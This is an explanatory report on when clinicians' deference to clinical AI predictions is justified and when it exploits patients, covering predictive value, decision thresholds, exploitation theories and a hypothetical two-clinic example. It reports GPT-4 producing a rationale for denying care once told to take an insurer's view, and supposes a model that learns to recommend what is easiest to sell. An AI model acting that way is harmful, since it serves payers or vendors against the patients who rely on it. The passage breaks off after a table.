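# Human Oversight of Clinical AI: When Deferring to a Machine Prediction Is Ethical and When It Is Exploitative

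## What does it mean for a clinician to defer to a machine prediction?

Hospitals and clinics use software to make clinical predictions, which are estimates of what disease a patient has, what is likely to happen to her, or how she would respond to a treatment. A statistical model computes the prediction, mostly from the patient's electronic record. The doctor or nurse who receives it can read the result but often cannot retrace how the model reached it. The patient can check even less, and she is ill and depends on the people treating her. Medical ethicists ask when a clinician may let such a prediction guide a patient's care, but they less often ask when doing so takes unfair advantage of the patient.

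Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, faced an ordinary version of this problem a few years before Scientific American described it in February 2026. He was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Then Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter. Failing kidneys cannot clear much extra fluid, and it can collect in the lungs. Hart objected, and according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Incident 1374* (2026), a physician stepped in and ordered a different treatment.

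This is one nurse's recollection, and the database lists the alert's developer as unknown, so the case can't show how often such things happen. The flag may well have been right, since low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis and dialysis catheters are a common route for infection. But the action the hospital had attached to the flag did not fit this woman. A clinician can defer to an estimate without deferring to the action recommended with it.

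### How a model arrives at a number

A developer starts with the records of past patients whose outcomes are already known: say, 100,000 hospital admissions, each with the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a mark for whether she developed sepsis. One of the simplest models in common use, logistic regression, gives each of these variables a weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability:

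p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are one patient's values and the b's are the weights. Training searches for the weights that bring the probabilities as close as possible to what happened to past patients. A neural network is trained on the same principle, but it replaces the weighted sum with a much larger calculation whose individual weights a doctor cannot interpret. The developer then tests the model on patients whose records were not used in training.

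Suppose the model gives a new patient a 0.12 probability of sepsis. If the model is sound, about 12 in 100 past patients with similar records developed sepsis. The probability applies a fact about that group to her, and it reflects only what someone entered in the record. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2024) lists the usual reasons such predictions fail. Models often perform worse outside the setting their data came from, they tend to be overconfident, and their performance can decay as patients and practice change. Hatherley discusses only "locked" models, whose weights the developer has frozen, so they do not learn from their mistakes on the ward and someone else has to notice those mistakes.

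### Tools that advise, sort or act

According to Hatherley, the vast majority of clinical AI tools on the market are decision-support systems, which advise clinicians, as opposed to treatment-delivery systems such as surgical robots. A Mondaq legal overview of AI in Australian healthcare gives the example of the Ibex platform, which assesses pathology slides and supplies information that may guide the patient's management. The clinician has both the case and the output and can compare them.

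Other tools sort patients before any clinician has formed a view. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University that uses patients' electronic records to alert staff before they suspect anything. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) relays the university's claims that the tool catches cases 2 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods and has cut deaths by nearly 20%. Those are large benefits if the figures hold up, but they come from the institution that built the tool. A nurse who responds to an alert can disagree with it, but when the tool doesn't flag a patient, there may be nothing to prompt anyone to question its output.

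A few tools produce results that take effect without a clinician's judgement on the case. An early one, IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a screening result that no specialist has to confirm. Radiotherapy software such as RayStation proposes a treatment plan and may also administer the treatment, but, as Mondaq notes, only after an authorised user has reviewed and approved the plan.

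A tool's labeled category does not settle how far its output determines care in practice, because the hospital chooses what follows from that output. The Henderson hospital and Nebraska Medicine both have a score and a protocol, but they connect them differently. In Henderson, the flag led straight to an instruction to give fluids. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), a high score from Nebraska Medicine's sepsis warning system prompts the nurse to screen the patient for infection. The nurse starts the protocol of laboratory tests and fluids only if the screening suggests infection, and notifies the physician or other provider at the same time.

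### What a flag is worth

Four measures describe how good a tool's predictions are. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. A clinician who sees a flag doesn't yet know whether the patient has the disease, so she needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have it. (Its counterpart, the negative predictive value, is the share of unflagged patients who don't.) Calibration, the fourth measure, is how closely the tool's predicted probabilities match the actual rates of disease.

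Take a disease that 1% of patients have, and a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 patients the numbers come out like this:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged patients, 90 have the disease, which is about 15%. The tool sounds excellent and yet more than five in six of its alarms are false, simply because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1 and a small error rate on a huge group yields a lot of errors. In general:

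positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the same tool is used on a ward where 10% of patients have the disease, the probability that a flagged patient has it rises to 67%. To interpret a flag, a clinician therefore needs to know how common the disease is among her own patients, as well as the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a tool that never flagged anyone would be right for 99% of the original 10,000 patients, compared with about 95% for this tool.

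The 15% flag is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of disease fifteenfold. That is a good reason to examine the patient, but it usually doesn't justify giving her a risky treatment without an examination.

A model is well calibrated if about 20 in 100 of the patients it assigns a 20% risk have the disease or go on to have the event. A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it reported double each patient's true risk, so that 5% became 10% and 20% became 40%, the order of the patients would not change, but a doctor who took the numbers at face value would treat too many of them.

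Calibration matters because someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk p above which the hospital recommends a test or treatment. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or when p exceeds H / (B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. For a patient on dialysis, fluids do more harm and perhaps less good. If the harm and benefit were equal, the threshold would be 50%. Hart could have fully accepted the model's estimate and still have been right to withhold the fluids, because the protocol's threshold suited patients with working kidneys.

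### Relying, deferring and overseeing

A clinician relies on a prediction when she acts on it, whether or not she believes it. A doctor who orders a blood test because of a sepsis alert has relied on the alert, even if she thinks it is probably false. A clinician defers to a prediction when she lets it replace her own judgement about what to believe or do. The doctor would be deferring if she began treatment because of the alert without judging for herself whether the patient had sepsis. A clinician can also defer in action only, as Hart would have done if he had started the fluids despite his doubts because the protocol required it and the charge nurse told him to.

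Human oversight is review by a person who has the authority, information and time to change or reject an output. Hart had the information but does not seem to have had the authority, since it took a physician to change the treatment. A hospital that counts any nurse at the bedside as oversight would have counted him even if nobody had listened to him.

Deference also comes in degrees. In its weakest form, which is hardly deference at all, a clinician examines the patient, forms a view, and then consults the machine's score as she might consult a textbook.

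She may go further and give the output weight, adjusting her own estimate by an amount that depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose her examination suggests a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a flag is 18 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it (0.90 divided by 0.05). Multiplying her odds by 18 gives 18 to 9, a probability of 67%. This calculation is valid only if the flag adds evidence that she has not already counted. If the low blood pressure that worried her also drove the score, she has counted it twice. A clinician who cannot see what went into a score has trouble telling how much of it is new evidence.

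A clinician defers more when she follows the output by default, doing what the tool recommends unless she finds a reason not to. Protocols often require this, whether or not she would have chosen it. The dialysis catheter can still change the decision, provided that somebody examines the patient before the treatment starts and is listened to. In the most extreme form of deference, the clinician approves the output without reading it, so the record shows a human decision that involved no human judgement. Haste can lead to this, and so can automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

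The scale measures how much the output determines the doctor's decision, not how well the patient fares. When a tool is very good, a doctor who consults it but follows her own hunch may do more harm than one who follows it by default.

### How common this is, and who has a stake in it

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of responding US physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release on the same survey gives the share of users as 81% because it also counts physicians who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offers. The growth appears real, but the association warns that the years are not strictly comparable, since it lengthened the list of applications and began counting partial responses.

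Most of this use has little to do with prediction. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% of physicians used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. But a survey like this can easily miss a risk score that runs inside the hospital's record system. The 9% who were uncertain may reflect this, and physicians who don't know a tool is there can hardly decide how far to defer to it.

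Other surveys give lower figures. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that AI use rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January 2026, based on a poll of 3,151 physician members of Doximity, a professional network for US health workers. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% of the 2,757 doctors and nurses surveyed by the publisher Elsevier in 118 countries used AI for work, while 37% called AI tools trustworthy. In the United States, only 19% called them trustworthy. If those answers are roughly right, many clinicians rely on tools they do not trust.

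Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 *JAMA* paper on OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. That percentage is approximate because the researchers used a language model to sort the queries. An answer about the literature is also not always a prediction about one patient. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. This finding bears most on deference, because doctors are less able to tell a good answer from a bad one outside their own field. Three of the paper's co-authors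 work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data.

Patients have the most to gain from a good prediction, which can lead to earlier treatment or reveal a missed disease, and they suffer the physical harm from a bad one. Clinicians may save time and catch what they would have overlooked, but they risk being blamed for the machine's errors and slowly losing skill. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear liability rules first and requirements to disclose AI use to patients last.

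Hospitals can gain in ways only loosely connected to any one patient's good. The American Hospital Association case study *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI* credits nurse-led protocols and KATE, an AI triage tool, with raising the hospital's compliance with a standard sepsis-care measure from 54% to 90%. The tool's vendor, Mednition, supplied the study, and compliance means that staff completed the listed steps, which for a patient like Hart's could include the wrong one. FDA clearance of the Johns Hopkins system also makes it possible for Medicare and Medicaid to pay hospitals for using it. Insurers save money when a prediction averts a long stay, and they can use their own predictions to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it.

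Developers earn money from sales, data and sometimes advertising. OpenEvidence expects between $400 million and $500 million from advertisers this year, according to *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the Italian daily *Avvenire* that draws on the *Financial Times*. The column adds that nobody claims the advertisements determine the treatments. Exploitation requires taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability, so a developer does not exploit anyone merely by profiting from a doctor's question. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair.

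## What makes reliance on a prediction exploitative rather than mistaken?

A clinic can exploit a patient even when the prediction it relies on is accurate, and an inaccurate prediction does not by itself mean that anyone has exploited her. Distinguishing exploitation from error requires an account of unfair advantage, and philosophers have offered several.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets out some common ground on what counts as exploitation. A chess player who exploits a weak defence does nothing wrong, so exploitation in the moral sense requires more than using a weakness. An exploiter must also gain from it. The entry compares two complaints about medical training, that students suffer insults and that interns work long hours for low pay. The insults are abuse, but nobody gains from them in any normal sense. Hospitals or their patients may well gain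 from the interns' cheap labour, so it makes sense to call that exploitation.

### Four accounts of exploitation

In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer asks how we can tell that a doctor who has sex with his patients is exploiting them, and whether exploitation is seriously wrong when the other person consents and gains. A hiker lost in the desert might pay a passing seller $1,000 for a bottle of water, and both would be better off than if they had never met. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she even keeps 99.9% of the value that the sale creates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the wrong can't lie in the seller's taking the larger share. Wertheimer compares the price with what the water would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. The hiker is almost $1,000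 worse off than she would be with a sale at that fair price, though still better off than with no sale.

Wood (1995), in an essay also called *Exploitation*, denies that exploitation is unjust by definition. He thinks exploitation could be widespread in a fundamentally just society and would still nearly always be bad. In his view, most of us object to using another person's vulnerability for one's own ends, even if that person consents. The ends need not be selfish. Wood imagines a patriot who blackmails a collaborating official into helping to overthrow a puppet government. The patriot may gain nothing personally and may expect to die, but he still exploits the official. By the same reasoning, a hospital that frightened patients into needless scans would exploit them even if it spent the money on a children's ward.

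Robert Goodin argued in 1987 that exploiters seek advantage in situations where they ought not to, and so break a duty to protect the vulnerable, however those people became vulnerable. Hillel Steiner disagrees, because he thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice from which the exploiter profits. An oncologist who overcharged a desperate cancer patient would be exploiting her under Goodin's definition, but might not be under Steiner's unless some injustice had left her with nowhere else to go, because a tumour is not itself an injustice.

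Ruth Sample (2003) describes exploitation as a failure to respect another person's value. This can mean neglecting what the person needs for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, or treating as a commodity some part of them that nobody should trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, needs may be a poor measure of fairness, since a rich man can get an unfair price for his yacht and still have everything he needs.

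These accounts can disagree even in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman with chest pain arrives at night at the only clinic in her town, and the clinic sells her a heart scan that a model has recommended. If she needs the scan and pays the usual price, Wertheimer would not find the sale unfair, and Sample would not find that the clinic had neglected her needs. Wood could still object if the clinic used her fear to make the sale, and Goodin's judgment would depend on whether the clinic was protecting her or taking advantage of her. If she is rich and the clinic charges her triple, Wertheimer would clearly object, but Sample's account struggles to explain the wrong because her needs are met. If the clinic knows she doesn't need the scan, all four philosophers could object. Wertheimer could say that informed buyers in a market wouldn't buy a useless scan, Wood that the clinic used her fear, Goodin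 that it failed to protect her, and Sample that it failed to respect her.

### How patients are vulnerable

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with having a body that can feel pain, get sick and die. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as living in a town with one clinic. They call vulnerability pathogenic when a relationship or an institution creates it or makes it worse, which can happen even when the institution is trying to help.

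Software that scores American patients for their risk of opioid addiction and misuse may be an example of the pathogenic kind. Physicians are expected to consider the score when deciding on treatment. *Automated opioid risk scores* argues that these systems have unwarranted authority and make it harder for patients and physicians to understand each other, particularly when the patient belongs to a vulnerable group. A patient in pain then has to contest the score as well as persuade the doctor. The paper calls the result hermeneutical injustice, meaning roughly that people lose the means to make their own experience understood. This is wrong in itself, but it is exploitation only if someone also gains from it.

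Patients are also vulnerable because they lack expert knowledge. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, points out that laypeople often can't assess an expert's reasons or decide between two experts who disagree, so they remain open to betrayal even after taking some care over whom to believe. A predictive model makes this harder because the clinician can't fully check it either. A second opinion, the patient's usual remedy, may come from a doctor looking at the same score.

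### Trust, reliance and fiduciary duty

People rely on many things they don't trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier says that to trust someone is to depend on her good will, which means accepting that she could do harm and expecting that she won't. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier models trust on entrusting, in which one person leaves something she cares about in another's charge, with some discretion over how to look after it.

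Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, applies the distinction to clinical software. He contrasts a thief, who relies on a homeowner to go out at nine every Monday, with a man in chronic pain who trusts the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. Software has no motives and therefore no good will, and blaming it for a wrong diagnosis makes no sense. A patient can therefore rely on it but can't trust it. She can trust her physician, and Hatherley derives the physician's fiduciary duty from the patient's vulnerability and the power it gives the physician over her. This duty requires the physician to use that power for the patient, not for herself or some other end.

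Barimah adds that experts take on an obligation when they invite trust. A scientist who advises people has asked for their trust, unlike one who works in a laboratory and never addresses the public. A clinician who tells a patient "I recommend this scan" therefore seems to have vouched for the recommendation, even if a model produced it.

In ordinary bargaining, neither side has to look after the other, because the buyer knows what the item is worth to her. Suppose the owner of an old television would take $50 for it and a buyer would pay up to $100. If they settle on $75, each is $25 better off. A patient, however, doesn't know what a scan is worth to her until someone tells her how likely she is to be ill. She may want it badly at a 20% risk and not at all at 1%. The clinic that sells the scan also supplies the estimate that determines what she would pay for it.

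Wertheimer's imaginary market excludes ignorance and desperation, but patients are usually ignorant of medicine and sometimes desperate. Bargaining harder would not help them, so the fiduciary duty has to protect them as competition for informed customers protects people who buy televisions. Clinicians may still charge for their knowledge. Universities also sell information that their students lack, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and tuition fees are not unfair for that reason alone.

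### Error, negligence and other wrongs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Ferguson holds that one person exploits another only if he gains unfairly from her and believes, or ought to have believed, that his gain wrongs her. This condition about belief helps to separate exploitation from a mistake. Ferguson argues that without it exploitation would be everywhere, because most transactions are probably a little unfair to someone, and often nobody can tell to whom. The words "ought to have believed" are meant to rule out convenient ignorance. Some slaveholders, for example, may have sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races, but they had plenty of evidence against it.

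An honest error involves no unfair gain. For example, a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 2% risk of sepsis and her doctor reasonably sends her home, but she develops sepsis. Negligence is a failure to take proper care, whether or not anyone gains from it. A hospital is negligent if it never tests a model on its own patients and so misses cases that a month of checking would have revealed. If its managers skip the test to save money and count on patients never finding out, they are also exploiting those patients.

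Deception and exploitation often occur together, but either can occur alone. A doctor might tell a reluctant patient that the model predicted a 30% risk for her when it predicted 10%, purely to get her to take a drug he thinks she needs. He has deceived her without taking anything for himself. A clinic can exploit a patient without saying anything false by recommending the more expensive of two adequate tests and never mentioning the other.

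Paternalism means overriding someone's wishes for her own good. If a patient declines a treatment and her doctor gives it to her anyway because a model predicts that she will benefit, he acts paternalistically. Baier illustrates the same fault with a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. He means well, but the parents had not entrusted him with decorating the nursery.

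A tool is biased when it serves some groups better than others. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* gives the example of a system that improves diagnosis for patients of European ancestry but performs worse for patients of African ancestry. This is unjust even if nobody profits from it. A vendor would be exploiting patients if it knew about the gap and kept selling the system to hospitals that mostly treated patients of African ancestry, because neither the hospitals nor their patients could detect the gap.

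### A four-question test

The test below joins these theories to clinical predictions, and it is this report's own:

1. Who gains when the clinician or the patient defers to the prediction?
2. Does the gain depend on the patient's being unable to check the prediction or go elsewhere?
3. Does the patient get less than the clinician or institution owes her?
4. Would the arrangement survive if she knew all about it?

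The question of who gains is included because writers on exploitation nearly all agree that exploiters benefit. Following Wood, we count gains that are neither financial nor selfish. The question about checking and leaving is needed because people can profit from a misfortune without exploiting anyone. Matt Zwolinski describes a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder gains from the owner's bad luck, but he would earn the same from a customer who had compared ten quotes.

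The hardest part is saying what the patient is owed. Wertheimer would ask whether the terms are fair, Sample whether the patient's needs are met, and Goodin whether the patient is protected. A clinician's fiduciary duty gives a more definite standard. She owes the patient the recommendation she would make if she had nothing to gain from it.

The question about disclosure adapts a test from Baier. She holds that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. Doctors usually keep their professional pride after learning that patients rely on it, but patients do not stay ignorant or gullible once they learn that a doctor is relying on that.

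On this test, an arrangement is exploitative when someone gains from the deference, the gain depends on the patient's inability to check the prediction or leave, and she gets less than her due. A patient's response to disclosure is evidence rather than a further condition, because it can mislead in both directions. A patient at the only clinic in town may learn everything and stay because she has no alternative, while another may reject an excellent tool because she dislikes computers. Baier herself has reservations about the test, because it assumes people have enough self-respect to mind being taken advantage of and considers only two parties at a time, which makes it hard to apply when a hospital, a vendor and an insurer are all involved.

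The four questions omit Ferguson's condition because they are about arrangements, while his condition is about whether a particular person is to blame. But a clinic that has worked through the questions can hardly claim ignorance afterwards.

In *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) observe that the private sector funds a growing share of medical AI research, and they warn of trade-offs between benefits to patients and benefits to industry. Moezzi and Hofmann (2026) come closer to the question of exploitation in *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They analysed the marketing of four dental AI companies and found that it promoted diagnostic tools partly as a way to increase revenue by getting patients to accept more treatment. They judge this by the standard principles of biomedical ethics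 (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) and by professional ethics, not by a theory of exploitation. Because their evidence is vendors' advertising to dentists, it does not show what dentists then do to patients.

### Two clinics with the same tool

Two hypothetical heart clinics, Northside and Southside, use the same model to estimate each patient's risk of having a dangerously narrowed artery. The model is equally accurate at both. If the risk is high enough, the clinic recommends an invasive test, and treatment follows if the test finds dangerous narrowing. Northside has a fixed budget, while Southside receives $200 from the test's supplier for each recommendation that a patient accepts.

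Suppose the test brings 9 units of benefit to a patient who has the disease and 1 unit of harm to a patient who doesn't, so that the right decision threshold is again 10%. Each clinic sees 1,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the disease | Average net benefit of the test, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | +1.0 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 600 | 6 | −0.9 |

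Northside recommends the test to the 100 patients with a 20% risk. Southside lowers its threshold to 4% and recommends the test to 400. If they all accept, Southside earns $80,000 instead of the $20,000 it would have earned with a 10% threshold. The extra 300 tests find 15 people with the disease, a benefit of 135 units, but put 285 healthy people through the procedure, a harm of 285 units. Overall, the patients are 150 units worse off. Yet the model's probabilities are equally accurate at both, and Southside can truthfully advertise that it finds 35 cases while Northside finds 20.

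The lower threshold earns Southside an extra $60,000, and that money depends on patients not knowing the facts. A woman who knew that her risk was 5%, and that the test does more harm than good on average at that risk, would have little reason to agree to it. She also gets less than the clinic owes her, because without the payment it would have had no reason to recommend the test. Southside probably couldn't continue the arrangement if a notice in the waiting room explained the $200. It is exploiting these patients, including the 15 who turn out to have the disease. Those 15 were lucky, but the clinic gave them the same bad advice as the other 285.

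Now suppose that Southside keeps its threshold at 10%. Its patients get the same advice as Northside's, and the clinic still collects $20,000. The payment gives the clinic an incentive to recommend too many tests, but the clinic has not acted on it. This conflict of interest is a good reason to disclose or end the payment, but by the four questions it isn't exploitation, because the patients get what the clinic owes them. Wood might judge the clinic more harshly if its staff had come to see frightened patients only as a source of $200 each.

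A fixed budget doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because Northside keeps whatever it doesn't spend on tests. If its managers raised the threshold to 25%, the clinic would recommend no tests, save the cost of 100 and leave 20 sick people undiagnosed. Those patients would be even less likely to notice than Southside's, because they would never hear about the test.

The doctor at either clinic may know nothing about this. If the managers set the threshold in the software and her screen shows only whether the model recommends a test, she may follow the recommendation in good faith. She would then be making a mistake while her employer exploited the patient. Whether she should have known depends on what she could reasonably have found out.

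### Can a patient who benefits be exploited?

Some philosophers defend the non-worseness claim, which holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with her at all. The claim applies only if one had a right not to deal with her, both sides gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. It has some intuitive force. People don't usually blame those who stay at home after a natural disaster, so it seems odd to blame the one person who turns up to sell generators, even at inflated prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of the claim.

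A clinic can't do much to justify a referral by showing that the patient is better off than if it had done nothing, because a clinician who has taken on a patient has no right to walk away from her. Suppose Southside sends a patient with a 20% risk for an invasive test that pays the clinic a commission. The test is worth 1 unit to her on average, but a harmless scan that pays no commission would have been worth 1.5. She is better off than if the clinic had done nothing, but half a unit worse off than she should be. Her consent doesn't count for much either, since she gave it without hearing about the scan.

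The objection has some force on the question of what to do about an exploitative clinic. Wertheimer separates the moral weight of exploitation, which is how wrong it is, from its moral force, which includes whether outsiders should intervene. If Southside were the only heart clinic for 200 miles and couldn't stay open without the commissions, a regulator who shut it down would leave its high-risk patients worse off. The state has milder options, and Wood notes that it can refuse to support an exploitative arrangement without prohibiting it, as when courts won't help a lender collect usurious interest. A court might likewise refuse to enforce Southside's contract with the supplier, although that wouldn't help patients if the clinic then closed for lack of money.

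### Can a machine exploit anyone?

The model at Southside doesn't seem to exploit anybody, because a machine has no interests and so can't gain from anyone's vulnerability. Hatherley's argument that software has no motives supports this. But someone receives the $80,000. Hatherley says that when a system misdiagnoses a patient, people look to its designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital for someone to blame. Those are also the people to examine when a system is used against a patient's interests.

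A company's interests can easily enter a clinical AI system. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case that Isaac Kohane, the editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, presented at a healthcare innovation bootcamp. When GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, was told to take the perspective of a health insurance representative, it produced a scientifically grounded rationale for denying care, although the facts about the patient had not changed. This is one case with an old model, but the important step was the instruction, and a company could write a similar one into a product without telling the doctors and patients who use it.

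After a workshop with 14 academic experts, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* that trust in medical AI ultimately centres on people, including the intentions and actions of those who design and manage the systems.

The exploiter is harder to identify when nobody gave such an instruction. A developer might train a model to predict which recommendations patients will accept, because acceptance is easy to record, and the model might come to recommend whatever is easiest to sell. Nobody at the developer or the hospital would have decided to overtreat anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the structures that make people vulnerable with the people who benefit from their vulnerability, so it may be a mistake to say that the system as a whole exploits patients. The hospital benefits here,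 and Ferguson's condition depends on what it ought to have believed. If its rate of invasive tests doubles after it installs the tool, and its income rises with them, it has good reason to investigate. If it keeps the money and doesn't investigate, it can no longer call the overtreatment an honest mistake.

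## When is a clinician justified in deferring to a prediction?

Even a clinician with nothing to gain from her recommendation has to decide how far to follow a model. She can fail her patient by following it too readily or by ignoring it when it is right. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem about evidence, in which the clinician has to work out what to believe when she has a source that she can't inspect and that may have a better record than her own.

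### The case for following the better predictor

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that a doctor has an epistemic obligation, or one about what to believe, to follow a system that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than she is. They argue by analogy with a general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan and should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more about such scans and makes fewer mistakes with them. If a machine outperforms the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should defer to the machine.

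The obligation to defer has exceptions. A doctor may have practical know-how that nobody can write into software, or a patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted care. Either might excuse a doctor for departing from the machine's recommendation.

The argument also requires the machine to outperform clinicians, which Bjerring and Busch assume because they are writing mostly about future systems. One of their examples, a system that recommends referrals for patients with retinal disease, made errors in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. But the differences between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. A machine's advantage over doctors who see only a scan may therefore disappear when the doctors have also examined the patient.

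Even a superior machine creates a problem for patient-centred medicine, which treats patients as partners who share information and deliberate with their doctors. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, a highly accurate neural network predicts that a patient called Mary has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. Her doctor believes the prediction but can't tell her why her risk is so high. In a second version, the network ranks surgical removal of both breasts as her best treatment, but she strongly prefers one that the network predicts is unlikely to work. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't explain why surgery is so much more likely to work. Mary therefore arguably can't make an informed decision, and a doctor who follows the evidence seems to fail to treat her as a partner.

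The bioethicist Alex London, whom Bjerring and Busch quote, points out that opaque decisions were already common in medicine, because doctors often don't know why a treatment works. Bjerring and Busch answer that a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug can still tell the patient who took part in the trials and how researchers measured the effect, while a network might rely on a baffling mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. This answer isn't very convincing, because a properly tested network also comes with facts about whom researchers tested it on and how often it was right. A drug trial also rarely tells a patient why the drug should work for her in particular. A doctor may have less to tell a patient about a network's prediction than about a drug, but the difference looks like one of degree.

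Some of the pressure to defer comes from the role a clinic gives its software. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, gathered the views of 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, nearly all by interview. (Melanographers are technicians who photograph and screen patients' skin.) Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had some experience with AI tools. They described AI as one tool among many, a check on a decision already made, a second opinion on hard cases, or an expert guide to consult before deciding. Partridge and colleagues suggest that once a clinic treats AI as the expert, clinicians will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice. This is their interpretation, not something they measured, but it is plausible. If it is right, a clinic could create an obligation to defer before anyone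 had shown that deference was warranted.

The clinicians also thought that beginners have the most to gain from an AI's advice but are the least able to notice its mistakes. Many of the experienced clinicians consulted AI only after making up their minds, and some said they enjoyed it when the AI agreed. Deciding first protects their independence, but a clinician who dismisses the AI whenever it disagrees gains reassurance but not accuracy. One dermatologist would remove a worrying lesion even if the AI called it benign. This may be reasonable however good the AI is, because removing a harmless mole does far less harm than leaving a melanoma, so even a small chance of melanoma can justify removal.

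### Replacing evidence or adding to it

An epistemic authority on a subject is someone, or perhaps something, in a much better position than we are to know about it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Arnon Keren, who defines such an authority as one whose expressed belief gives us both a reason to share it and a second-order reason to disregard other relevant evidence we may have. Philosophers call this disregarding of other evidence preemption. A patient who accepts her doctor's diagnosis usually does something like it, since she doesn't average the diagnosis with her own guess.

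In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether doctors should replace their own reasons with an AI's verdict. The main argument for doing so, which he traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, is that if a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often if you simply adopt its verdict. On this view, mixing in your own judgement only dilutes the better source with a worse one.

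Simple numbers show both the force of this argument and its limits. Suppose a doctor is right about whether patients have a disease in 80% of cases and a tool is right in 90%, and that neither is more likely to err when the other does. Out of 100 patients, they are both right about 72 and both wrong about 2. They disagree about the remaining 26, and the tool is right in 18 of those disagreements and the doctor in 8. Her results depend on how she handles the 26:

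| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own view | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 |
| Always follows the tool | 90 |
| Overrides the tool 8 times and is right in 6 of them | 94 |

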